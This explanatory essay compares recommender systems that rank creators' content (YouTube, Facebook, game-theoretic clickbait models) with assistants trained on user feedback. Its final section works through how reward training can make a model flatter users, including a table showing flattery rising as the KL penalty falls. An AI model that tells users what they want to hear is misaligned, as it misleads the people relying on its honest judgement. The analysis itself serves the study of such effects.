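# Selecting Other People's Content and Generating Content Directly: Where Optimization Harm Arises

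## How recommenders and generative assistants deliver content

A recommender system is software that ranks existing items and chooses which of them to show each user. Other people made most of those items, such as the videos on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed, and the films on Netflix. A generative assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, composes its own replies using a language model, a program that produces text by predicting likely next words. Companies adjust both kinds of product according to how people react to them.

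That difference matters most when the content is harmful. A recommender might show a teenager a video that encourages crash dieting, which somebody filmed and the company's software picked out of a catalogue. If an assistant gives the same encouragement, the model wrote it when the teenager asked.

### From the metric to a creator's item

A company tunes its recommender to raise an engagement metric, a measured user reaction such as clicks, watch time or thumbs-up. Engineers use records of past reactions to train a ranker, a model that predicts how a particular user will react to a particular item. A large platform has too many items to score them all on every visit, so the system retrieves a smaller set of candidates, then scores and orders those. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares recommenders with ad blockers, spam filters and automated financial advisers,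 describes this process.

The ranking order determines whose videos get seen. YouTube creates a new ranking for each viewer when they open the site. Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, explained this to creators in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade publication PPC Land. He said the system starts with a viewer and finds videos for them, while many creators imagine that it starts with a video and finds an audience.

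Exposure brings creators (the people and organisations that make the items) their audience and often their income, so they respond to it by changing what they make or by leaving. *Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tenneholtz) gives a toy example of creators leaving. Eight users share two creators. Five users are closer in taste to one creator and three to the other, and a creator who draws fewer than four users leaves. If the ranker sends everyone to the nearest match, the less popular creator leaves and three users are left with their second choice. Both creators would stay if the ranker sent the less popular one a nearly indifferent user from the group of five. The model is deliberately crude, but it shows that a ranking also affects which items will be available to rank later.

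In a recommender, the user watches something that a creator made. The system records the user's reaction, and the ranker trains on it.

### From feedback to the model's own words

Generative assistants are also trained on people's reactions. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and paid raters compare replies and choose the better one. The developer turns these judgements into a reward, a number that stands for how good a reply is, often by training a second model to predict human approval. Further training then adjusts the assistant's weights, the numerical settings that determine which words it produces, so that high-reward replies become more likely. When a user types a question, the assistant writes the reply itself.

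Human authors still influence what a generative assistant writes, because its model first learned to write from an enormous body of human text. But they mostly wrote that text for other readers, without the assistant's reward in mind, and they have no chance to respond to the reward before it shapes the assistant's replies. Creators whose work is distributed by a recommender can respond to what it rewards when they decide what to make.

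Let *I* be the set of items that creators have made. In the simplest case, the ranker shows user *u* the item *i* in *I* with the highest predicted metric, *m*(*u*, *i*). (Real rankers combine several predictions and add rules about safety and variety.) However much engineers tune the ranker, it cannot beat the best-scoring item in *I* unless someone makes a new one. An assistant with weights *θ* assigns a probability to every possible reply *y* to a prompt *x*, and training changes *θ* to raise the average reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The reply is limited by the model's ability and how far the developer lets training push it, rather than by a set of existing items.

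### Proxies, pressure and YouTube's change of metric

A company might want to know whether people are glad they watched a video, but it cannot observe this directly for millions of viewers. Instead, it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. According to *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022), most recommenders act to raise metrics that are easy to measure but match users' best interests only imperfectly.

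Optimization pressure is the effect that repeated tuning toward a metric has on what users see. It comes from both machine learning and the people who run it. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics as targets both for building its recommendation software and for paying its staff. The pressure helps users when the metric matches what they want, but when it doesn't, each further round of tuning can move the content further from what they want.

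YouTube's move from clicks to watch time is the best-known case of a company swapping one proxy for another. Its features for finding videos had favoured those that attracted clicks, but in 2011, by its own later account, YouTube learned that a click did not mean that anyone had watched. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, might click on several promising thumbnails and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour those that kept viewers watching, and in October it announced that search would do the same. Some creators had already begun to shorten or lengthen their videos in response. YouTube (2012) told creators that it would value a video's contribution to a longer session on the site, including whatever the viewer watched next.

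According to YouTube, views immediately fell by 20 percent. In a 2012 post, the company said viewing time across the site immediately rose. It gave no underlying data for either claim. If both are roughly right, most of that first change must have come from reordering existing videos, because creators could not have produced a new catalogue overnight.

In 2012 YouTube treated watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, assuming that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. The company later retreated from that assumption. The employee who wrote its subsequent account conceded that "not all watchtime is equal" and admitted to spending late nights on random videos when the time could have gone to learning a language. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time they spend on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".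 It trains a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. This is probably an improvement, but the predicted rating is still a rather indirect proxy, because it estimates a survey answer that itself stands in for satisfaction. By 2026 Beaupré was telling creators that no metric on its own is a good indicator of value.

Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in circulation for YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks had favoured misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time served viewers better. The other is that longer sessions carry more advertising. The explanations are compatible, and YouTube's own announcement gives some support to each, since it mentions both happier viewers and more revenue for its partners within three sentences. The research that Gamba and colleagues review has not resolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction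 or favours videos that hold people who later wish they had stopped.

### Where the contrast comes from

Concern about recommenders' metrics predates the comparison with assistants. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders pose an alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. They wrote that thousands of engineers work on making popular recommenders increase metrics such as clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. A better-aligned recommender would favor what its users would choose if they had more information and more time to think. Their main reason for working on this was that recommenders already have billions of users, so researchers could use them to test methods that more powerful AI will need and find out fairly soon which ones fail.

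The essay also claimed that the result was extremely addictive software, with side effects ranging from damaged relationships to political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged in an added note that the evidence for concrete harms attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

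They are right about the spillover argument, which needs only a real gap between the metric and users' interests. Their estimate of the direct harm is less well supported. They start with 2.4 billion hours of use a day, or 100 million years of user time per year, and assume that aligned recommenders would make that time 1 percent better. This gives an annual loss of a million quality-adjusted life years (one such year is a year in full health). The result depends on the 1 percent figure, for which they offer no source. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

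Vendrov and Nixon listed personal assistant software as a less central kind of recommender, and one of the improvements they proposed was a recommender that users could talk to about their long-term goals. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media's business model, separated the two technologies more sharply in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. In a recorded talk, *The AI Dilemma* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), they called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, or "curation AI", and large language models the "second contact", or "creation AI". In a newspaper essay published the same day as the talk, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that social media companies had used primitive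 AI to curate what users made, selecting whatever would get the most reaction. The new models could generate the language themselves, and the three expected companies to use that ability for profit and power in the same way.

The essay is advocacy, and its history is much more confident than the evidence. It states as fact that the AI behind social media increased polarization, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy", and links in support to two newspaper stories about Facebook and an opinion poll. Seventeen months earlier, Vendrov and Nixon had backed away from similar claims. There is also some evidence on the other side, although it comes from YouTube, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The company reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. If engagement always favoured such videos, we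 would expect watch time to have fallen.

The distinction between curating and creating still holds, because it describes how two kinds of product work and doesn't depend on whether news feeds have harmed anyone.

### The concentration claim and the accountability claim

Take the creators out of the chain, and two things might follow.

The concentration claim is that removing human creators concentrates optimization pressure in the model. In a recommender, the pressure acts on the ranker, which decides what to show, and on many creators, who each decide what to make. In an assistant, on this claim, it acts on a single set of weights, which produces the replies for everyone who uses that model. The claim concerns where the pressure goes and does not imply that the total is larger, since creators might have been absorbing the pressure or adding to it. The claim would be false if most of what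 pushes an assistant's replies toward approval lay outside the weights, for example in the instructions a company attaches to the model or in web pages the assistant looks up and paraphrases.

The accountability claim is that removing human creators makes outputs easier to audit and responsibility easier to assign. An audit is a structured test, by insiders or outsiders, of what a system shows or says and why. The reasoning is that a developer can be questioned about its model's words in a way that a platform cannot be questioned about a stranger's video. But one part of the claim can be true without the other. Everyone might agree that the developer is responsible for a reply that only the user ever saw. Or researchers might collect thousands of replies while lawyers still dispute who is responsible for them.

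The concentration claim and the accountability claim can both be true. The first is about where optimization pressure acts, and the second is about who can see the result and answer for it. If a town replaces hundreds of private wells with one waterworks, a fault there reaches every tap, but inspectors have only one place to test and one operator to hold to account. If the operator locks the gates and publishes nothing, the town has the concentrated risk without the easier inspection. Similarly, evidence that an assistant's pressure is concentrated in one model does not show that outsiders can examine that model, and a clear rule about who answers for its replies would not make the pressure less concentrated.

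## How a ranking algorithm changes what human creators make

Creators rarely know a platform's ranking formula, but they can see what it does to their audience. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) notes that popular YouTube creators can look up how many people watched a video, who they were, how they arrived and what kept them engaged. If one kind of video reaches more people, the creator can make the next one more like it. Other creators can copy the successful video without seeing any figures.

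The supply response is the change in what creators make once they learn what the ranking rewards. It happens more slowly than the ranking change that causes it, because creators have to notice the new pattern, plan something different and film it. The ranker then has new videos to choose from and new reactions to train on, which can start the cycle again.

### Competing on quality and tricks

Researchers often study how creators respond to a ranking algorithm as a game, in which each creator picks the best item to make given what the others are making. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no creator could do better by changing only their own. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models such a game for platforms whose engagement metric rises with both good work and manipulation.

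Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality, *q*, and its amount of gaming tricks, *g*. Quality takes effort and benefits users. Gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline, raise engagement but make the user worse off. It takes less effort to raise engagement through tricks than through quality.

All the creators choose what to make at the same time. A user then arrives, with some tolerance for tricks. The platform discards any item that would leave this user worse off than going elsewhere, and shows the most engaging item that remains, breaking ties at random. A creator earns 1 if their item is shown, but bears the cost of making it either way, so each creator tries to maximize the probability of being shown minus the cost.

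For example, suppose that engagement is *q* + *g*, the user's utility is *q* − 2*g*, and going elsewhere is worth 0 to the user. Each unit of quality (*q*) takes a creator one unit of effort, and tricks (*g*) take none.

| Item | Quality (*q*) | Tricks (*g*) | Engagement (*q* + *g*) | User's utility (*q* − 2*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B with tricks added | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

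The platform shows A, although B took more work and is much better for the user. B's creator can win by adding tricks up to the limit the user will accept, which is half the item's quality. A's creator must then improve A to win again, and the higher quality allows even more tricks. At equilibrium, every item has as many tricks as its quality allows, so the user sees the highest-quality item on the platform but gets no benefit from it.

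Immorlica and colleagues find that quality and tricks rise together. In their game, users tolerate more tricks when the work is good, so a creator who improves the work can also use more tricks. We might have expected creators to specialize instead, some in careful work and others in clickbait.

Surprisingly, when all users in the game have the same tolerance, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort. In the illustration, suppose a creator is willing to put in five units of effort. If tricks take no effort, all five units go into quality, and the item has *q* = 5 and *g* = 2.5. If each unit of tricks takes half a unit of effort, the same five units produce only *q* = 4 and *g* = 2. The creator cannot leave out the tricks and put all five units into quality, because that item would score 5 and lose to a rival's 6.

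Immorlica and colleagues take this as an argument for publishing ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. The argument is weaker than it looks because the user's utility in the illustration is zero at both levels of gaming effort, so the extra quality does the user no good. Making tricks effortless also doesn't protect quality when users differ. With *N* groups of users whose tolerances are far enough apart, Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which average quality is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 if the platform could rank by quality directly.

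Their second result concerns realized engagement, which is the engagement users produce once creators have adapted. For a fixed catalogue, ranking by engagement maximizes engagement. But when users' tolerances vary widely, a creator cannot suit everyone with one item and aims at a single group. That group is a small share of the audience, so winning it justifies only a small effort. If the platform ranked by quality, creators would have no reason to use tricks and would all compete for the whole audience, and the platform could end up with more engagement. When all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking does at least as well as quality ranking. Platforms cannot observe quality directly, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that user surveys might provide a rough substitute.

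The best-known claim in the paper is that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. When recommendations are chosen at random from acceptable items, creators gain nothing by trying harder, so they make the lowest-effort item that users will accept. In the illustration, that item is worth 0 to users, the same as they get from engagement ranking. But if users get 1 from any item, even one that took no effort, utility becomes 1 + *q* − 2*g*. Random recommendation then gives users 1, while engagement ranking gives them 0 because creators add tricks until the extra benefit is gone.

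Engagement ranking is strictly worse than random recommendation only if effortless content has some value. The theorem also assumes that all users tolerate tricks equally. With two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues construct some cases in which engagement ranking does better than random recommendation and others in which it does worse.

The game leaves out some factors that would make the outcome worse for users and others that would make it better. Its users can judge an item before they consume it, so they never end up below zero. Real users could do worse, because a misleading thumbnail fools viewers until after they click. The game also leaves out creators who would refuse to use a trick even if it benefited them.

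Immorlica and colleagues tested one of their predictions, that better items contain more tricks, on data from a survey that had asked 1,730 people about the top ten tweets in their personalized Twitter feed and the top ten in a chronological one. They measured tricks by readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of favorites (Twitter's likes). The correlation between the two was 0.131 in personalized feeds and 0.086 in chronological ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, it was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

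The paper suggests that the correlations are weak because people use the anger scale differently. That may be so, but using favorites to measure quality is a bigger problem. Favorites are a form of engagement, so if anger attracts favorites, the same correlation would appear among tweets of identical quality. The test does not examine the results on realized engagement and user welfare, which remain theorems.

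### Predicting the response before launch

Companies usually try out a new ranking with an A/B test, which gives it to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. This works for users, who react within minutes, but not for creators, who take much longer to adapt. A company also cannot easily give each creator a different ranking, because it would have to show each creator's work to only some of the users.

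Hron and colleagues proposed simulating the creators instead, in what they call a pre-deployment audit. Their model, the exposure game, applies to recommenders that represent every user and every item as a list of numbers. The more closely an item's list *s* matches a user's list *c*, the higher the predicted preference, which is the inner product ⟨*c*, *s*⟩. Creators compete for a fixed pool of attention by choosing where to place their items. The probability that user *c* sees creator *i*'s item is

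*p*ᵢ(*c*) = exp(⟨*c*, *s*ᵢ⟩/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(⟨*c*, *s*ⱼ⟩/*τ*).

The temperature, *τ*, controls how widely the system spreads exposure. Near zero, the best match gets all of it. A higher value gives more exposure to weaker matches, as when a platform tries out items to learn how people react to them (exploration).

The researchers run the audit by training a recommender on real ratings and then holding both it and the users fixed. Simulated creators then move their items in small steps toward greater exposure until no small step increases it, and the researchers look at where the items end up. Hron and colleagues did this with film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and music data from 13,698 LastFM users, with either 10 or 100 simulated creators.

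At the highest reported temperature, which means the most exploration, the simulated creators made nearly identical items designed for the average user. At lower temperatures they spread out into niches. Exploration scatters a niche creator's recommendations among people who don't want them, so the creator does better by making something with broad appeal. Many engineers would expect the opposite, since exploration also gives unusual items more chances. The level of detail in the recommender also had an effect. When it described each MovieLens user with 50 numbers instead of 3, the creators aimed more at men, who were 71 percent of the users.

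A company could use this method to spot problems before anyone sees the new content, whereas an audit of a live feed examines what people are already seeing. The method's value depends on whether real creators behave like the simulated ones, which know everything about the users and can place an item exactly where they want. Hron and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as definitive, and say that a lack of access to privately owned platforms hindered their evaluation of the model.

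Exploration also looks better in a different simulation. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators keep to their subjects and decide only how much to make. If the ranking nearly always sends users to their closest match, another post wins a creator few extra viewers, so creators post less. Exploration makes users slightly less satisfied in the short run, but creators produce more. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the variety of content and the other its volume. A company that ran only one of these audits could easily draw the wrong conclusion about exploration. Neither model includes gaming tricks, so a company could not have used them to predict clickbait.

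### Exposure as a subsidy

A platform can also deliberately use exposure to reward creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money only from advertising. The platform can use viewers' attention to show ads, which brings in money now, or to give creators an audience, which encourages them to make better content that attracts more attention later.

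In the model, a creator with ability *θ* who puts in effort *e* produces quality *q* = *θe*. Watching an item takes attention that every viewer values at *c*. A viewer who values quality at *v* gets *vq* − *c* from an item in their favorite category and −*c* from anything else. The most profitable algorithm sometimes shows people items worth less to them than the attention they take. Chen and colleagues call these recommendations attention subsidies. The viewer loses a little, but the creator gains an audience and works harder, so the creator's other viewers get better content.

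The platform allocates the subsidies according to creators' ability. Creators below a certain ability get no viewers, while those just above it get a substantial number, a jump that Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. Creators of moderate ability receive subsidized viewers who like their category. The most able may also receive viewers who prefer a different category.

If the platform can also pay creators money, the model predicts (under a mild condition) that the platform will motivate less able creators with exposure alone and more able ones with a fixed amount of exposure plus cash. If advertising becomes more lucrative, rewarding creators with exposure forgoes more revenue, so the platform pays more cash and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations.

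Similarly, in the toy example by Boutilier and colleagues, sending one nearly indifferent user to a struggling creator kept that creator on the platform. Chen and colleagues extend this logic from whether creators stay to how hard they work. If they are right, an irrelevant video may appear in someone's feed to motivate creators, rather than by mistake or to hold that viewer's attention. Their evidence from real platforms is fairly weak, however. They note that TikTok and YouTube both combine exposure with payments, which fits their model but would also fit many others.

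### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would put more weight on interactions between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site and get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz reviewed internal documents for the Wall Street Journal and reported another reason for the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

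Under the new metric, "meaningful social interactions", a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how well the people involved knew each other. Before those adjustments, ten significant comments would earn a post 300 points, three times as many as a hundred likes. The points, as Hagey and Horwitz describe them, did not distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

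That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed list about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

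Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In April 2019 two of the company's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative. The team explicitly attributed this to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid them, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

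These accounts directly describe how creators responded to the algorithm, but they come from people with something to gain by blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, according to the data firm Comscore, and political parties would no doubt rather blame an algorithm for their attacks than themselves. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, with no comparison group. Still, the estimate is unflattering to the team that made it, and Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously, concluding in internal memos that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

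Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but this is much weaker evidence. The rise happened over the 15 months after clashes about Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Those clashes came before the ranking change and could have made political debate angrier under any ranking formula.

Facebook's engineers later found a partial remedy, which was to weaken the formula's preference for posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. The people running the company were therefore adding to the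 optimization pressure from the software.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Stone is probably right, but Peretti had claimed only that the formula changed what publishers chose to produce.

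### Likes and outrage

The Spanish parties acted deliberately, but ordinary users might learn the same lesson just by noticing which of their posts other people like.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether likes and shares lead Twitter users to express more outrage. They trained a program on 26,000 hand-labeled tweets to recognize moral outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. Their statistical model predicted that a user who received twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage would express 2 to 3 percent more of it the next day. The estimate controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much feedback their other tweets received.

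The effect was small, although it could add up over many days, and it was even smaller among people who had been tweeting longer. It was also weaker in ideologically extreme networks, where users expressed more outrage to begin with. Brady and colleagues suggest that people in those networks can see what is normal from their feeds, so they don't need to learn it from likes as much.

The researchers acknowledge that the Twitter data cannot establish cause, so they also ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. Each participant saw a simulated Twitter feed and then chose to post either an outraged tweet or a neutral one in each of 30 rounds. When outrage earned more likes, people chose it more often as the rounds went on. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they increasingly chose those.

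So people can learn restraint as well as anger from likes. This fits the idea of a supply response, in which creators move toward whatever the system rewards. But the experimenters gave people an incentive to collect likes, so the results show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but are weaker evidence of how much they care about likes without that incentive. Brady and colleagues also never varied a ranking algorithm. They argue, plausibly, that rankers affect outrage by determining how many people see a post, and so how many can like it, but their data do not measure this.

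### Experiments on exposure

Several platforms have run experiments that randomly vary how much exposure creators get. These experiments are the best evidence that exposure changes creators' behavior, but most of them measured how much creators posted rather than what they posted.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports an experiment in which Facebook showed posts from a random 2 percent of its content producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26 percent more likes and 9 percent more comments than another random 2 percent, but posted only 0.19 percent more.

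One reason for such small effects may be that creators take time to respond. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) tested a ranking method that accounts for competition among creators. Among creators with more than 1,000 followers, the number active each day was 0.2 percent lower than in the comparison group in the first week, 0.24 percent higher in the second and 0.48 percent higher in the third. The researchers thought that three weeks might be too short for most creators to respond. Engineers at a platform that receives over 4 million videos a day write in *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) that a single experiment rarely reveals a rise in the number of active creators, because activity grows so gradually.

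Observational data avoid the wait but bring other problems. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), by LinkedIn researchers, found that members who got more feedback went on to create more, but enthusiastic members might attract more feedback and post more anyway. Yao and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, report that Instagram creators post more often when the recommender sends them more traffic, and that extra traffic for popular creators often discourages less prominent ones. They withhold the details under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't check the size of either effect.

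Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* reports a larger effect from an experiment on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms, which stopped recommending a set of very popular creators to some users. Those users watched 1.34 percent less video and uploaded 2.71 percent more videos of their own. Their audience had not grown, but they had seen videos by less popular people, which may have made posting seem more worthwhile or more achievable. A ranking can therefore affect how much people create through what it shows them, as well as through how many viewers it sends them.

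These experiments give good reason to believe that ranking changes how much content people make, usually by a few percent at most over the periods tested. They provide little evidence on whether an engagement metric makes content angrier or more misleading. The evidence on that question comes from the accounts that publishers and parties gave Facebook, and from the learning that Brady and colleagues observed. I would trust that evidence on the direction of the effect more than any estimate of its size.

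### Does the audience drive supply?

Creators may be giving viewers what they want, with the ranking only helping viewers find it. Munger and Phillips (2022) make the most developed case for this view in *Right-Wing YouTube*. They dispute the claim that YouTube's recommendations turn moderate viewers into extremists, which an earlier version of their paper called the "Zombie Bite" theory, as Horta Ribeiro (2019) notes in a response.

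In their account, an audience for far-right video may have existed before the videos did. They point to unemployment, social isolation and distrust of mainstream institutions as reasons people might want such material. Cable television offered little of it, because a traditional broadcast needs a large team. On YouTube, one person with a webcam can produce an hour of video in an hour and earn money from advertising or donations. Once the videos existed, people who already wanted them could switch to them.

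The timing gives this view some support. Munger and Phillips found that viewing of far-right channels had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such content. Most of the recent growth in right-wing political video had come from mainstream conservatives. If recommendations had been steadily producing extremists, we would expect far-right viewing to have kept growing until YouTube intervened.

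This is a serious problem for the strongest version of the radicalization story, but less of one for the supply response, which requires only that creators adapt to the ranking, whether or not the ranking changes anybody's politics. Munger and Phillips themselves include recommendations among the forces that shape supply, and describe creators choosing tags and clickbait titles to improve their chances of being recommended. They also admit that outsiders cannot be sure whether a video drew viewers because people were interested in it or because the algorithm favored it.

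Munger has since moved closer to the supply response. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), he makes audience measurement technology the central mechanism. YouTube creators see their audience as counts of likes and views. If they respond to those counts, they are responding to demand as the platform measures it, so the choice of measure affects what they make.

The same point holds in the illustrative game, where users always want quality and dislike tricks. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators fill their items with tricks, and if it could rank by quality, they would have no reason to use any. Demand limits what creators can offer, because users refuse anything worse than going elsewhere. Within that limit, the ranking determines what creators compete to make. This fits the account of the Polish party's team, who said that its posts became more negative because Facebook had changed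 the formula, and did not say that Polish voters had started to want more attacks.

Measured demand also depends on what a platform has already shown people. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to discourage late-night use. But late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and the increases lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. According to the researchers, the campaign exposed users to content they turned out to like, and the recommender learned preferences from their reactions that it would not have learned from ordinary use.

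Both sides can find support here. Users did want the promoted content, as Munger and Phillips would expect, but the recommender did not detect that demand until the campaign showed them the content. Audience figures from before the campaign would have been a poor guide for creators to what viewers would watch.

The effect of a ranking change on supply also depends on why people make videos. In a project summary for a *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger proposed testing whether viewers' comments on a channel's earlier videos predict what it makes later. If extremist videos come mostly from ideologues, he reasons, YouTube would have to demote, suspend or ban the people who make them. If they come from people seeking profit, it could take away the reason to make more by removing the advertising money from individual videos. A change in ranking would likewise lead profit-seekers to make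 different videos, while committed ideologues would probably keep making the same ones for a smaller audience.

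## How user feedback changes what a language model writes

A creator who wants a bigger audience has to work out what the ranking algorithm promotes and then make something new. When a company trains an assistant on feedback, its own software does both jobs by having the model write sample replies, scoring them, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. OpenAI then trains it on feedback, using several reward signals. Some concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, which affects what the finished model writes.

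### The training objective

Training for reward alone can push a model into strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. According to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, many training methods try to maximize the same quantity:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

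Here *π*₀ is the starting model and *π* is the model in training. The first term is the average reward, *r*, for a reply *y* to a prompt *x*. The second term uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of ln(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)) over the replies that *π* generates. A reply that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. *β* sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

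The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

*π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

To find it, multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan. The starting model replies frankly 90 percent of the time and flatters the user 10 percent of the time. Users like the flattery, so a flattering reply gets one more unit of reward than a frank one. The flattery would be an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

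| *β* | Chance of flattery at the optimum | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 nats |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% | 2.30 nats |

The users' preference is the same in every row. When the penalty for departing from the original model is high, the model's behavior stays close to the original, and when the penalty is low, the model flatters nearly everyone.

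### Training compared with selection

A developer can also use the reward without changing the weights. In best-of-*n* selection, the system draws *n* replies from the starting model and shows the user the one with the highest score. If the assistant in the example drew 16 replies each time, at least one would be flattering in 81 percent of cases, and the user would see a flattering reply. Training with *β* at 0.25 gives a similar result.

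Choosing the best of *n* sampled replies changes the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, which is about 1.8 for *n* = 16 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. Researchers commonly treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely replies, for instance, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

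The difference between selection and training becomes large when the high-scoring reply is rare. Suppose the starting model would write that reply once in a million attempts. Selecting the best of *n* samples multiplies this probability by *n* at most, so with 1,000 samples the reply is selected only about once in a thousand tries. Training has no such limit. If the rare reply earns one more unit of reward than anything else and *β* is 0.05, the optimal model writes it 99.8 percent of the time.

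Real training has to find the rare reply first, which it can do in stages. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares best-of-*n* selection with reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model on rewards. It describes selection as a very local search around the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning begins from the model the previous step produced. Once mild flattery is common, the next batch of samples will probably include some stronger flattery, which training can then reward. Reinforcement learning therefore usually moves a model much further from its starting point than selection does, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes.

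A recommender works like best-of-*n* selection. If we treat a catalogue of 1,000 videos as 1,000 independent draws from what creators make, the same 5.9-nat limit applies. An assistant in training doesn't select from a fixed pool. Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, the only firm limit is that a reply the starting model could never write stays impossible. But language models give some small probability to almost any text.

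These figures do not measure harm. The limit on selection rises with the size of the catalogue, and for a billion videos it is 19.7 nats, more than the 13.8 it takes to make the one-in-a-million reply nearly certain. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, because a model can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. If training raised the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a thousand to certainty for 2 percent of users and changed nothing for anyone else, the average divergence would be only 0.14 nats, which is less than picking the better of two replies can produce.

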